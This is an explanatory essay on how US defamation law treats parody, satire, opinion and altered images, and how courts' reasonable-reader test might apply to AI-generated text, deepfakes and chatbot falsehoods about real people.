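# Parody and Satire Defenses in Defamation Law Applied to Generative AI

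## Defamation, parody and the kinds of AI case

Defamation is a legal claim for injury to a person's reputation by a false statement of fact. It is traditionally divided into libel, for written or otherwise fixed statements, and slander, for spoken ones. The Digital Media Law Project, an online legal guide, treats falsity as the crux of both. A true statement that harms someone's reputation may support a different claim, but not defamation. Because the statement must also be one of fact, the law leaves a good deal of room for mockery, such as a cartoon that draws a senator as a vulture, which makes no literal claim about the senator. Generative AI makes it harder to tell mockery from a statement of fact. Anyone can now make a joke about a real person look like a news photograph, and chatbots produce false statements about real people that nobody meant as a joke.

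Defamation in the United States is state law, within limits set by the First Amendment, so the details vary by state, but the core elements vary much less. In a 1987 opinion, the Rhode Island Supreme Court required a false and defamatory statement about someone else, an unprivileged publication to a third party, at least negligence and, for some statements, proof of damage. The court took this list from the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, a widely cited summary of American common law. The American Law Institute, the association of judges, lawyers and scholars that writes the Restatements, is replacing it. In 2026 its members approved the first defamation chapter of the *Restatement of the Law Third, Torts*, subject to amendments.

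### What the plaintiff has to prove

The first element is a false statement of fact. Lyrissa Lidsky, who leads the rewriting with Robert Post, told The ALI Adviser that the statement must be factual rather than opinion, verifiable, and materially false. Verifiability is the practical test. "He took $40,000 from the pension fund" passes because it can be checked against the accounts, while "he is a disgrace to the city" does not. In cases about public people or matters of public concern, the plaintiff must prove the statement false. In purely private matters, many states require the defendant to prove it true, according to the Digital Media Law Project.

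The statement must also be about an identifiable person. A name usually identifies someone, but a recognizable face or voice can too. This matters for AI-generated depictions, which are text, images, audio or video that a generative model produces about a real person. The person shown or described, called the depicted person, is the one who may sue.

Publication, the third element, means communicating the statement to at least one person other than its subject. Lidsky's example is a phone call in which she tells someone that he is a criminal and that she hates him. He may be badly upset, but nobody else has heard it, so nobody thinks less of him. Post adds that a person cannot publish a defamatory communication without actually knowing its content. Courts developed that rule for libraries, bookstores and news vendors, and it is unclear how it applies to a company whose system writes answers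 that no employee reads.

Defamation also involves harm to reputation. Post describes defamatory statements as false ones that, if true, would make other people think less of the plaintiff. Lost customers are the clearest evidence of this harm. Wolf River Electric, a Minnesota solar company, alleged in a March 2025 suit that it lost customers over an AI answer describing a nonexistent state lawsuit against it, according to the law firm Haynes Boone. Pictures can also harm a reputation. *A Legal Risk Taxonomy for Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2024) includes pictures, signs and effigies in its definition of libel. The new Restatement draft merges libel and slander into a single tort, so a court following it would not have to decide which one covers a cloned voice on a video.

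### Fault, and who counts as a public figure

The last element is fault, and the standard a plaintiff must meet depends on who the plaintiff is. Negligence, the lower standard, means that the publisher failed to take reasonable care to get the facts right. Actual malice, the higher standard, means that the publisher knew a statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. Despite the name, it does not require spite. In Sarah Palin's libel trial against the *New York Times*, the judge told the jury that to have published a statement recklessly, the editor had to have known "there was a high probability that it was false" and consciously chosen to disregard that risk. The jury found for the newspaper, as reported in JURIST's *US jury finds New York Times not liable for libel* (2025).

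The Supreme Court created the actual-malice rule for public officials in *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964) and later extended it to public figures. The line between public and private people comes mostly from *Gertz v. Robert Welch, Inc.* (1974). Elmer Gertz was a Chicago lawyer who represented the family of a youth whom a policeman had shot. A magazine of the John Birch Society, a far-right group, called him a "Leninist" and a "Communist-fronter" and implied that he had a criminal record. The managing editor did not check these claims. Gertz won a $50,000 verdict but lost it because the lower courts held that the magazine was protected when it wrote about a subject of public interest. The Supreme Court reversed.

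Justice Powell's opinion divides public figures into two groups. A few people have such power and influence that they are public figures for all purposes. More commonly, people become public figures for one controversy by thrusting themselves into it to influence the outcome. Gertz was neither kind. He was well known in his profession, but he never discussed the policeman's case with the press. The Court treated public figures differently from private people because public figures can usually answer a lie through the media and have accepted the risk of closer scrutiny. Powell thought that truly involuntary public figures "must be exceedingly rare", and on that reasoning a private person does not become a public figure merely because a meme about her spreads.

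Private plaintiffs can win more easily than public ones, though the Constitution still forbids liability without fault. If their state allows it, they can win by proving negligence, but then they recover only for actual injury. Presumed or punitive damages require proof of actual malice. A public plaintiff must prove actual malice by clear and convincing evidence to recover anything, and a failure to investigate is not enough on its own.

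Defamation awards can be large. In August 2026 an Alabama jury awarded $9.25 million to Kai Spears, a college basketball player whom the *New York Times* had wrongly placed at the scene of a fatal shooting, according to *New York Times correction over a college basketball player wrongly named* (2026), an Associated Press report in Fortune. The media commentator Dan Kennedy, in *Times v. Sullivan*, notes that $7.5 million of the award was punitive and expects the newspaper to appeal that portion. Under *Gertz*, the punitive damages cannot stand without actual malice.

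*Sullivan* has critics on the Court, but it remains the law. On June 29, 2026, the justices declined to hear the lawyer Alan Dershowitz's request to overrule it. Justice Thomas, joined by Justice Gorsuch, dissented in *Dershowitz v. Cable News Network, Inc.* (2026), arguing that the rule has no basis in the Constitution's text or history. The Court hears a case only if four justices vote to take it.

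These doctrines all depend on the state of mind or habits of a human publisher. Software has neither, so plaintiffs have to find fault in the people who built or ran it. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that the creator of a language model should be liable when a defective product design results in defamatory output. Public figures must prove actual malice, a stronger form of fault. Calvert (2026), in *Defamation by AI Hallucination*, examines the theory of Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist who is suing Google over its AI tools' statements about him. Starbuck wants to prove the company's actual malice partly from a chatbot's alleged disclosures about its maker.

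### Why parody usually falls outside the claim

Parody is a comic imitation of a person, work or style. Satire uses ridicule or exaggeration to criticize a person, institution or idea, with or without imitation. A fake campaign speech that imitates how the mayor talks is parody, while a mock-serious essay proposing the mayor for sainthood is satire. Many works are both, and the distinction rarely matters in defamation law.

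In US defamation law, the plaintiff must first show that the work makes a statement of fact about the depicted person. Parody normally defeats the claim at this step. If no reasonable reader would find such a statement in the work, the first element is missing, and whether the content is "false" doesn't matter. The best-known example is *Hustler Magazine v. Falwell* (1988), in which a jury found that nobody could reasonably take a mock advertisement as fact. Lawyers call this a "parody defense", but a defense in the strict sense is something the defendant raises and proves after the plaintiff has made out a case, such as a privilege to report what a witness said in court.

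In *Gertz*, Justice Powell wrote that under the First Amendment "there is no such thing as a false idea", and that false statements of fact have no constitutional value. Ridicule is protected as long as it conveys only an opinion of its target, but it can lose that protection by implying a false fact. According to CALI's torts casebook chapter *Introduction to Defamation's Elements at Common Law (Until 1964)*, opinions escape liability when they do not imply facts. A sketch of a mayor as a pirate implies no checkable fact. If the pirate is counting coins from a named contractor on the date of a real council vote, however, a viewer may well conclude that the mayor took a bribe.

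Under the reasonable-reader test, the outcome depends on whether a reasonable reader or viewer, seeing the whole work in context, would take it as stating actual facts about the person depicted. The joke does not have to be good or fair, but calling a work "satire" does not protect it if people reasonably read it as news. A satirist who misjudges the audience may still be protected by the fault element, since someone who honestly thought the joke was obvious may not have acted with actual malice. This helps most when the target is a public figure.

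### How a prompt becomes a depiction

A generative model is a program whose billions of numerical settings developers have tuned on a large collection of text, pictures or recordings. Users give it a request, called a prompt. A language model splits the prompt into word fragments, calculates which fragments are likely to come next, adds one to the text and repeats until the answer is complete. Many image generators start from random visual noise and remove it step by step, using the prompt as a guide. Video generators can do the same across a series of frames. A voice-cloning system takes a recording of someone speaking, often a short one, and generates new sentences with the same pitch and timbre. A deepfake is output that realistically shows or voices a real person doing or saying something they did not.

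None of these procedures, by itself, checks statements against the facts. A language model that has seen many crime reports can complete a sentence about a named person with a crime, because crimes usually follow in such sentences. A false statement that a model presents as true is called a hallucination. Hallucinations can look well sourced. *Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?* (2023) reports that invented accounts of crimes come with invented quotations from reputable newspapers, attributed to articles that do not exist. Many chatbots now search the web before they answer, which helps, but Petrova (2026), in *Over 10 percent of factual claims in Google's AI search summaries*, reported an analysis in which one in nine claims in those summaries lacked support in the source cited. An unsupported claim may still be true, but a reader who does not open the source cannot tell whether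 it is.

A model that generates false statements by accident will also write satire on request. The two can read almost identically, and only the circumstances (who asked for what, and what readers saw around the text) distinguish them. Classifying the case therefore comes before any question of doctrine.

### Four kinds of case

**User-made satire** is closest to the cases courts already know. For example, a user has an image generator draw her governor as a medieval king taxing the rain, and posts the picture on a social network. The user is a human author with a point to make, and the reasonable-reader test governs. The hard questions are how realistic the picture looks, whether a label (a notice on or beside the work that it is parody or made with AI) is decisive, and what happens when other people repost the picture without the label. A later question is who besides the user might be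 liable.

**A chatbot falsehood** involves no joke, so a parody defense doesn't apply. In 2023 the technologist Jeffery Battle sued Microsoft for $25 million because its Bing search engine had confused him with Jeffrey Battle, a convicted terrorist, and attributed an eighteen-year sentence to him. The developer's nearest equivalent to a parody defense is a disclaimer, a general warning that the system's output may be false, which a Georgia court counted in the developer's favor in *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025). Whether such a warning keeps a reasonable reader from believing a specific accusation is a separate question from whether the developer was at fault. The developer may also not be the only defendant. Haynes Boone gives the hypothetical example of a reporter who copies a chatbot's false account of a football player's arrest into an article, republishing it to a much larger audience.

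US courts have decided few of these disputes. Starbuck settled an earlier suit against Meta in August 2025, and on July 24, 2026, a court rejected Google's attempt to end his suit against it (Claims Journal, *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit*, 2026).

In cases of **repeated satire**, an AI system presents a human joke as fact. DuckDuckGo's search assistant told users that Donald Trump had died of rabies, a story linked to a Reddit forum whose members post absurdities to mislead AI systems, according to Tom's Guide's *DuckDuckGo's AI falsely claimed Donald Trump died of rabies*. The assistant cited an article from WKNA49, which Tom's Guide took for an official news channel, but AI Incident Database's *Incident 1644* lists the article as false. DuckDuckGo said its tool had been "deliberately tricked" and fixed the result.

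Readers who know they are on the forum would not take the joke as a statement of fact. The assistant's version drops that context, so a court applying the reasonable-reader test can reach opposite results for the same words. The court would also have to decide whether the company published a new statement or passed on someone else's, because Section 230, a US statute, shields online services and their users from liability for information that others provide. The rabies story would make a weak defamation claim because dying of a disease does not make people think less of the dead, but a joke about embezzlement would not face that obstacle.

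**A degrading deepfake excused as a joke** fits defamation least well. For example, a student might make a realistic sexual video of a classmate, send it around the school and, when she complains, say that everyone knew it was fake. If viewers believed the video, it asserted something false about her and she may have an ordinary defamation claim. If they did not, the excuse may defeat that claim even though she was still humiliated. Lidsky's phone call illustrates the same difference between distress and lost reputation. The classmate would then have to rely on intentional infliction of emotional distress, rights in her likeness, or the newer deepfake statutes. It would matter whether those laws make an exception for satire, and whether a sexual depiction of a private person could ever qualify.

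One item can fall into more than one of these categories as it spreads. For example, a user might ask a chatbot for a mock obituary of a celebrity and post it labeled as parody. Someone else might repost it with the label cropped out, and a search assistant might then report the death, and a scandal described in the obituary, as news. Each step may be a separate publication by a different party, to readers who saw the words in a different context.

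## Deciding whether a reasonable reader would take it as fact

The test that American courts apply to satire comes from a suit over a 1979 *Penthouse* story about "Charlene," a baton-twirling Miss Wyoming at the Miss America contest whose sexual skills make men levitate. Charlene wonders whether she could prevent a third world war the same way. The real Miss Wyoming that year, Kimerli Jayne Pring, sued for defamation and convinced a jury that readers would take Charlene to be her. The jury awarded her $26.5 million.

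In *Pring v. Penthouse* (1982), the Tenth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Wyoming and several nearby states, held that what a publication calls a story does not matter. The magazine's lawyers had described the story as a complete fantasy, but the court did not rely on that description or create an exemption for satire. It asked whether the disputed passages, in context, "could be reasonably understood as describing actual facts about the plaintiff" or as recounting "actual events in which she participated." Because the passages described levitation, which is impossible, the court concluded that no reader could have taken them literally and ordered the trial judge to dismiss the case.

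In *You Can't Be Serious*, Erickson and Bunker trace this reasoning to two Supreme Court cases about insults. In one, a newspaper reported that people at council meetings had called a developer's negotiating position "blackmail." In the other, a union newsletter printed a definition of "scab" that likened nonmembers to traitors. The justices held that no reader would have thought anyone was alleging a crime. Lawyers call such language rhetorical hyperbole.

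The dissenting Tenth Circuit judge in *Pring* argued that levitation was plainly invented, but that the sex act in the story was something a real person could have done. If a language model wrote a story in which a named mayor takes a bribe from a talking horse, the majority's approach suggests that readers would take the bribe as a joke because of the horse. Under the dissent's approach, the bribe could still be an accusation, and a court would have to ask what else in the story marks it as invented.

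### Falwell and the emotional distress claim

The trial judge in Jerry Falwell's suit against *Hustler* used the *Pring* wording in the jury instructions. The magazine had copied a Campari campaign in which celebrities talked about their "first time," meaning their first taste of the liqueur. In *Hustler*'s version, Falwell, a nationally known minister, recalls a drunken incestuous encounter with his mother in an outhouse. According to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Hustler Magazine v. Falwell*, a line at the bottom of the page read "ad parody — not to be taken seriously."

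Falwell lost his libel claim because the jurors found that nobody could reasonably understand the ad as describing actual facts about him. They still awarded him $100,000 in compensation, plus $50,000 in punitive damages each from *Hustler* and its publisher, Larry Flynt, for intentional infliction of emotional distress. That claim covers outrageous conduct that causes severe distress and does not require a false statement, so the libel finding did not defeat it. Flynt also helped Falwell's case by testifying that he wanted to "assassinate" Falwell's integrity.

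In *Hustler Magazine v. Falwell*, the U.S. Supreme Court held that public figures and public officials cannot recover for emotional distress over such a publication unless it also contains a false statement of fact made with actual malice. Chief Justice Rehnquist reasoned mainly that cruel motives cannot decide liability in debate about public figures, where people often speak out of dislike, and that "outrageous" is too subjective a standard because jurors could punish speech they found tasteless. He conceded that the ad was at best a distant and poor relation of the political cartoon, but doubted that anyone could state a principled rule separating the two.

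The Court therefore imported the actual-malice requirement from libel law, so that a public figure who lost on libel could not recover for the same publication through a different claim. Falwell could not meet the requirement because the jury had already found that the ad "could not reasonably have been interpreted as stating actual facts," so it contained no false statement of fact. Justice White agreed with the result but thought that *Sullivan* had little to do with the case, since the jury had found no assertion of fact. The holding covers public figures and officials, which leaves open how far it protects someone who ridicules a private person.

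### Milkovich and implied facts

After *Falwell*, lower courts still disagreed about how defamation law should treat opinion. Many had read Justice Powell's remark in *Gertz* about false ideas as creating a privilege for anything they could classify as opinion. The dispute reached the Supreme Court in a case over a newspaper column by J. Theodore Diadiun, which implied that Michael Milkovich, a high school wrestling coach in Ohio, had lied under oath. Ohio courts spent 15 years on whether that implication was fact or opinion.

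In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Milkovich v. Lorain Journal Co.* (1990), Rehnquist held that the First Amendment requires no separate opinion privilege because existing rules protect speakers enough. At least when the defendant is a media company, a statement on a matter of public concern must be provable as false before there can be liability. The Constitution also protects statements that cannot "reasonably [be] interpreted as stating actual facts" about an individual, which is the *Pring* test in slightly different words. The Court held that "a reasonable factfinder could conclude" that the statements in Diadiun's column "imply an assertion" of perjury. Nothing in the column's language signaled exaggeration, and an accusation of perjury can be proved true or false.

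The word "imply" is important for satirists because a work that is absurd on its surface may still lead readers to believe a specific accusation, as with the pirate mayor who counts a named contractor's coins.

### What judges weigh

Two later cases involved satire that looked like news and carried no label when it first appeared. In 1999 Texas authorities detained thirteen-year-old Christopher Beamon for five days over a Halloween story he had written for school about shooting a teacher and two classmates. The *Dallas Observer*, an alternative weekly, responded with "Stop the madness," a mock news article in which the same officials jail a six-year-old for her book report on *Where the Wild Things Are*. Juvenile court judge Darlene Whitten and district attorney Bruce Isaacks sued over the quotations the paper had invented for them, but lost in the Texas Supreme Court in *New Times, Inc.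 v. Isaacks* (2004).

The second case began in 2011, when *Esquire*'s politics blog posted a "BREAKING" report claiming that publisher Joseph Farah was recalling and pulping all 200,000 copies of *Where's the Birth Certificate?* one day after its release. The book, by Jerome Corsi, disputed President Obama's eligibility for office. Farah and Corsi sued for more than $100 million, alleging that bookstores actually pulled the book and customers asked for refunds. The D.C. Circuit upheld the dismissal of their suit in *Farah v. Esquire Magazine* (2013).

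In both cases, the judges considered the signs of satire together. In the *Observer* piece, officers shackle the child's ankles after reviewing a record that includes "spraying a boy with pineapple juice." A religious group calls itself the God Fearing Opponents of Freedom, or GOOF. Judge Whitten calls for "panic and overreaction," and the six-year-old comments on Salinger and Twain. The Texas court expected a reasonable reader to consider these clues together, even if someone might explain away any one of them. The *Esquire* post credits Corsi with a made-up book about a "Great Moon Landing Cover-Up" and quotes an anonymous insider who swears freely. It also carries the siren that the Drudge Report, a conservative news site, uses for its big stories, which the court took as a joke about sensational headlines.

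**The outlet** matters because people read a satirical weekly differently from a daily paper. The *Observer* had put the article in its "News" section, which gave Whitten and Isaacks a reasonable point. But the paper had no separate opinion section and had run commentary and satire under that heading before, including mock safety tips for light-rail passengers ("never lend your handgun to a stranger"). *Esquire*'s blog had also published satire before, including "Sex Tips from Donald Rumsfeld." An anonymous social media account that posts an AI-generated depiction often has no such track record, so its followers have less context for judging whether the post is satire.

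**The audience's background knowledge** mattered even more in *Farah*. The D.C. Circuit reads a publication as the readers "to whom it was addressed" would understand it, and it took the blog's readers to be politically informed people who knew about the birth certificate dispute. They would have known that Farah had been promoting the book for weeks. Farah hadn't changed his mind when the president released his long-form birth certificate three weeks before publication, so a sudden change of heart the day after the launch made no sense. In Texas, the Beamon case had made international news, and a reader who knew of it would recognize the article as a comment on it.

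This reasoning helps satirists least when the target is obscure, because a reader who has never heard of the person cannot tell that the story is out of character. Satirists face the same problem when a joke spreads beyond its original audience. The D.C. Circuit asked what followers of one blog would understand, and neither opinion explains what to do when most people who see a work do not know its context.

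The remaining factor is time to reflect. Satire often depends on a moment of belief, so the D.C. Circuit asked what a reasonable reader would think "after time for reflection" and gave that view more weight than her first reaction. Whitten and Isaacks argued that many people read only the opening paragraphs of an article. The Texas court answered that someone who forms a view after a sentence or two, out of context, is not reading reasonably. That reasoning suits a newspaper article better than a picture in a fast-moving feed, where the first glance may be the only one and an altered photograph may contain nothing else that reveals the joke.

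Judges decide at the start whether a publication can reasonably be read as stating facts, and in Texas an ambiguous publication goes to a jury. *Esquire* won on a motion to dismiss, before the parties had exchanged evidence, while *Penthouse* went through a trial and an appeal. The D.C. Circuit noted that long and expensive litigation can defeat the purpose of the First Amendment even if the speaker wins.

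### Which reader counts

According to Justia Verdict's *The Risks of Defamation on Blogs, Twitter, and Facebook* (2013), the reasonable reader differs from the average reader, who might or might not be reasonable. The Texas court borrowed a California judge's description of the reasonable person as "no dullard," someone of ordinary intelligence and learning who can tell satire from sincerity. This reader takes care but is not omniscient and does not have to research every claim.

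So proof of actual confusion does not settle a case. People believed the *Observer* story. The Vindicator's *High court* reported in 2004 that they included lawyers, college professors and other journalists, according to the plaintiffs' lawyer. Booksellers and reporters contacted Farah about the *Esquire* post. The Texas court noted that readers take *The Onion*, the satirical newspaper, seriously all the time. A Beijing newspaper once reported as news an *Onion* story that Congress was threatening to leave Washington unless it got a new Capitol with a retractable roof. If a few mistaken readers were enough to defeat the defense, almost no deadpan satire would be safe. A California court had earlier refused to treat the question as one for "a poll of readers."

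Courts give little weight to evidence of how actual readers understood a piece, even though it is the most direct evidence of how the piece reads. They rely more on the judge's own sense of what is obvious. Judges usually know the news, read whole articles and have a lawyer's brief explaining the jokes. A person hurt by a false story may reasonably wonder whether the reasonable reader a court describes resembles anyone who saw it.

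*Novak v. City of Parma* applied the same standard in a suit against police. In 2016 Anthony Novak made a Facebook page that imitated the official page of his Ohio town's police department and posted jokes on it, including a job notice that discouraged minorities from applying. Officers arrested him, and he spent four days in jail. After a jury acquitted him, he sued. The Sixth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Ohio, wrote in 2019 that the law does not judge parody by the most gullible person on Facebook. But in 2022 it ended his suit, holding that the officers could reasonably have believed that some of his conduct was not parody, because he had deleted comments calling the page fake and had copied the department's real warning about it.

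*The Onion* urged the Supreme Court to take the case in a brief that was itself partly a parody of a legal brief. It argued that parody works by imitating a serious form so closely that readers are briefly fooled before they catch on. It also argued that a notice at the top would give away the joke and that a reasonable reader does not need one. The justices declined to hear the case in February 2023, without ruling on the argument. The Sixth Circuit had decided only whether the officers had immunity from Novak's suit, not whether his page was defamatory, but its decision suggests that steps to keep readers fooled can count against a parodist.

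In 2010, the Tenth Circuit sided with the writer in another police case, holding that a Colorado student's newsletter was protected speech. The newsletter, *The Howling Pig*, mocked a professor through an invented character named "Junius Puke," and a prosecutor had approved a warrant to search the student's home. In a passage quoted by FIRE, a free-speech organization, the judges wrote that no reasonable reader would believe the professor had said what "Puke" said.

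### When satire fails the test

The *Observer* lost in the Texas Court of Appeals before it won the case. In *New Times, Inc. v. Isaacks* (2002), three judges found enough evidence for a jury to conclude that the same article stated facts. They thought the paper had given readers no obvious clue that the article was satire, citing its "News" heading, the lack of a disclaimer, and its connection to a real event. A nearby item about the staff's journalism awards made the page look more serious. The newspaper's lawyers called this the first US decision to let a jury hear a libel case brought by elected officials over political satire.

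The Texas Supreme Court reversed two years later, saying that the lower court had "underestimated the 'reasonable reader.'" It also corrected the lower court's facts, noting that the article was not the lead story and did not appear in the table of contents. But much of the disagreement was over how to interpret the same evidence. The lower court thought the tie to the Beamon case made the story more believable, while the Supreme Court thought it helped readers recognize what the story was satirizing. Because two careful courts reached opposite answers, a publisher of unmarked, realistic satire cannot reliably predict the result, even though published appellate decisions mostly favor satirists.

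The publisher of an invented tabloid story lost, although the story had a detail as impossible as any in *Pring*. *The Sun*, an American supermarket tabloid, ran a story about a 101-year-old newspaper carrier who quit because she was pregnant. It used a photograph of Nellie Mitchell, a real 96-year-old Arkansas woman who had delivered newspapers for decades. The jury rejected her libel claim but found for her on false light, a privacy claim for presenting someone to the public in a misleading way. The Eighth Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld that finding in *Peoples Bank & Trust v. Globe International* (1992). The publisher argued that nobody could believe the pregnancy. The court answered that the tabloid mixed true, false and half-true stories without telling readers which were which, and that even the publisher's own witnesses could not sort them at trial. A reader could doubt the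 pregnancy and still believe the rest. The story was not satire, since it made no point about Mitchell, but the reasoning would apply to a comic account that posts real news and AI-made inventions in the same style.

### The satirist who knows the story is false

A satirist knows that the story is false, and on its face that is enough for actual malice. Whitten and Isaacks therefore argued that every satirist has actual malice, so a public figure would not need to prove anything more about the satirist's state of mind.

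The Texas Supreme Court rejected the argument that knowledge of literal falsity is enough to prove actual malice, because Falwell would then have met the requirement that defeated him. *Hustler* knew that its interview was invented, and both sides agreed that it was. The court instead required the plaintiff to show that the publisher knew, or recklessly disregarded, that the piece could reasonably be interpreted as stating actual facts. The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press reported that the US Supreme Court declined to review the decision, which let it stand without endorsing it.

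Under this version, the evidence is about how the writer expected people to read the piece. Rose Farley, who wrote "Stop the madness," described discussing with an editor whether to fool readers with a prank or let them in on the joke, and they chose to let readers in. The editor-in-chief, Julie Lyons, explained that they made the child six because the law does not allow a child that young to be detained. After some readers believed the story, Lyons labeled the online version as satire and answered each person who asked. The court of appeals had treated the late label as a sign of guilt, but the Texas Supreme Court treated it as evidence that the paper had not meant to deceive anyone.

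The staff also admitted that they wanted to ridicule the two officials. This did not show actual malice, which concerns the writer's attitude toward the truth, not the target.

With AI-generated depictions, the prompt could play the same role as Farley's conversation with her editor. A prompt asking for a "ridiculous story with obvious clues" would help the user in court, but one asking for a fake arrest report "that people will believe" would not, even if the output contained a joke. This protection is weaker when the depicted person is private, because if a reasonable reader could take the piece as fact, a private plaintiff may need to prove only that the creator was careless about how it would read.

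### Fiction and slang

Some false statements about real people are neither parody nor opinion, yet nobody takes them at face value. In the film *American Hustle* (2013), a character named Rosalyn sets a foil-covered dish on fire in a microwave, then defends herself by saying she read in an article by Paul Brodeur that microwaves take the nutrition out of food. Brodeur, a real science journalist, had warned about microwaves in a 1977 book but had never made that claim, and he sued. The line was specific and checkable, and the film was not mocking him.

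In *Brodeur v. Atlas Entertainment* (2016), a California appeals court ended Paul Brodeur's suit over a line spoken by Rosalyn, a character in *American Hustle*. It relied on the state's anti-SLAPP law, which lets judges dismiss weak suits over speech on public issues at an early stage. Because the film was farcical and Rosalyn was unreliable, the court concluded that the line could not reasonably carry a defamatory meaning. The judges found the cases on opinion "instructive" but "not directly applicable." The same reasoning could protect a lie told by an obviously foolish character in an AI-written sketch. It would be harder to apply to a narrator the audience has reason to trust.

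In *Knievel v. ESPN* (2005), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, considered a photo caption on ESPN's website. The photo showed the motorcycle stuntman Evel Knievel with his wife and another woman, and the caption said that one is never too old to be a "pimp." Read literally, the caption accuses him of a crime. But because the rest of the site used youthful slang, the court concluded that readers would take the word as a compliment.

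Erickson and Bunker call such lines "plausible nonliteral assertions," words that could believably be literal but that the audience understands differently. They want courts to require the plaintiff to prove, as part of the defamation claim, that the audience would take the words literally. If nonliteral meaning is instead a constitutional defense, the defendant can lose it by failing to raise it, and some courts may limit it to media companies or matters of public concern. Those limits would most affect private users, such as someone who posts an AI-made sketch about a neighbor.

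## Judging images, voices and video that look real

Readers of the *Observer* and *Esquire* articles could recognize the joke from details such as a juvenile record for spraying pineapple juice. A realistic AI video may contain no such detail. Viewers know that anyone can type a false sentence, but most grew up treating a recording as evidence that something happened in front of a camera. Virginia Woolf wrote in 1938 that photographs are "statements of fact addressed to the eye." The reasonable-reader test still applies to pictures and sound, but a court has to be more careful about which facts a viewer would take from them.

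### Whether the footage is authentic and whether the event happened

Suppose a video shows a mayor taking an envelope of cash in a parking garage. A viewer may infer that the footage is authentic, meaning that a camera recorded it, and that the mayor took the money. People usually go from the first conclusion to the second without noticing, but a viewer can believe either one without the other. People watching a television reenactment of a bank robbery know that the robbers are actors and still believe that somebody robbed the bank. Viewers of a genuine photograph may realize that an odd camera angle makes it seem to show something that never happened.

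In a defamation case over an AI-generated video of a mayor taking bribes, the main question is whether viewers would believe that he takes bribes, because that belief harms his reputation. Proof that everyone recognized the video as AI-made therefore doesn't settle the case. Even an obvious cartoon of the same scene, printed beside an article about city contracts, could lead readers to believe that the mayor is corrupt.

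A fake can sometimes defame a person by appearing authentic. In *Byrd v. Hustler Magazine* (1983), a Florida appeals court considered a doctored picture of a man making an obscene gesture. The court agreed that the picture alone would have given the impression that he had posed for it, but ruled for the magazine because a caption revealed the doctoring. *Pornographic Deepfakes and Ugly Social Facts*, a student note in the *Michigan Law Review*, applies the same idea to sexual deepfakes. A convincing one conveys both that a woman performed the acts shown and that she took part in making pornography.

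Absurd content can defeat both inferences even when the picture is flawless. Suppose a video shows the mayor swallowing a city bus. Because nobody can do that, the viewer knows that no camera recorded it, and she has no reason to think that anything like it happened. The court in *Pring* reached the same result for a printed story about levitation, and its reasoning did not depend on the medium.

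The absurdity has to extend to the accusation itself, though. Law360's *Deepfake Mocks Judge Spearheading Judiciary Deepfake Rule* describes an AI video about a New York federal judge who is developing policies for fabricated recordings. The video depicts him as a maniacal Nazi who recently sent a private equity executive to prison "for being a Republican." A viewer can easily see that the performance is fake and still believe that politics influenced the sentence. A defamation suit over that impression would be weak, because the impression is closer to an opinion about the judge's motives than to a checkable fact, and because a federal judge would have to prove actual malice. But if the video had also shown him taking money from the executive's business rival, the Nazi caricature would give its maker much less protection.

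A video that Donald Trump posted in September 2025 gives mixed signals in another way. It alters footage of two Democratic leaders in Congress, adding a fake sombrero and mustache to Hakeem Jeffries and an imitation of Chuck Schumer's voice saying that the party has no voters left. The sombrero shows viewers that the picture is altered, but it is a less clear sign that the voice is fake, and people who only hear the clip miss it. Their clue is the words, because party leaders do not usually tell reporters that their party has no voters left.

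A plausible scene doesn't prevent either inference. The mayor with the envelope does nothing impossible, or even unusual for a corrupt official, so the clip's creator would have to point to something outside the scene, such as the account's history, a label, or a fact that viewers already knew. That can work, as it did for *Esquire* and its politically informed readers, but the clip may be shared without that context. A comic idea that is safe in text can therefore be risky in video. The headline "Mayor Accepts Envelope, Forgets to Look Surprised" reads as a joke because of its wording, which a realistic clip of the same moment would lack.

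A reasonable viewer's inferences will also change as people learn what AI can do. A careful person may now want a second source before believing an anonymous clip, so defendants can argue that no reasonable person trusts video anymore. That argument would protect the most convincing fakes along with the obvious ones, and it would get stronger as more people made fakes. A judge can avoid this by asking whether the particular clip, or where it appeared, gave viewers a reason to doubt it.

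### A photograph that nobody believed

American courts dealt with misleading pictures long before generative AI, and the most difficult precedent involves a real photograph. In 1934 an advertisement for Camel cigarettes showed Crawford Burton, a New York stockbroker and amateur jockey, holding his saddle. The girth, the strap that goes under the horse, hung so that it looked like an enormous exposed penis. The caption read "Get a lift with a Camel."

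According to Time's *Camel Jockey*, brokers at the New York Stock Exchange waved copies of *Collier's* magazine at Burton and jeered until he could not work. He stayed home for days. He sued Crowell, the magazine's publisher, for $75,000, and the trial judge dismissed the case, ruling that the advertisement was "not libelous."

The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court for New York and two neighboring states, reversed in *Burton v. Crowell Publishing* (1936). The photograph was authentic, and Judge Learned Hand accepted that the advertisement asserted nothing false about Burton, since everyone could see that the effect was a camera error. Hand held that Burton had a claim anyway, because the picture made him a "preposterously ridiculous spectacle" and the obviousness of the error only added to the amusement. Hand thought that truth was a defense because people have a strong interest in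 telling the truth, and that a picture asserting nothing did not serve that interest. A jury later awarded Burton $2,500.

*Defamation in the time of Deepfakes* (George, 2024) describes another ruling of the period that treated ridicule as enough for defamation. In 1930 a New York court sided with the wrestler Stanislaus Zbyszko, whose photograph had appeared next to a gorilla's in an article on evolution, with a caption saying the two were "Not Fundamentally Different" in physique. The comparison would not have led readers to believe anything false about Zbyszko.

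### Altered photographs that made a false claim

The Iowa Supreme Court's *Kiesau v. Bantz* (2004) is an easier case because the picture was a lie. Tracey Bantz, a deputy sheriff, took a photograph of a fellow officer, Crystal Kiesau, standing with her police dog in front of her vehicle. Bantz altered it to make her breasts appear exposed, then showed and emailed it to others. Kiesau sued for defamation and invasion of privacy. The court upheld a finding that the picture was libel per se, meaning libel so plainly harmful that the law presumes damage to reputation.

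A person could really have posed the way Kiesau seemed to in the picture, so its content gave the email's recipients no reason to doubt it. If Bantz had called it an office prank, that would have explained his motive but not changed what the picture appeared to show.

Two other rulings follow the same reasoning. In *Morsette v. "The Final Call"* (2003), a New York appeals court found that a photograph doctored to show a woman in prison clothes "fairly implied that she was a criminal." In *Tharpe v. Lawidjaja* (2014), a federal court in Virginia found that sexually explicit altered photographs of a man were defamatory. Accompanying messages called him a "porn star," and the court thought they suggested he was unfit to coach youth soccer.

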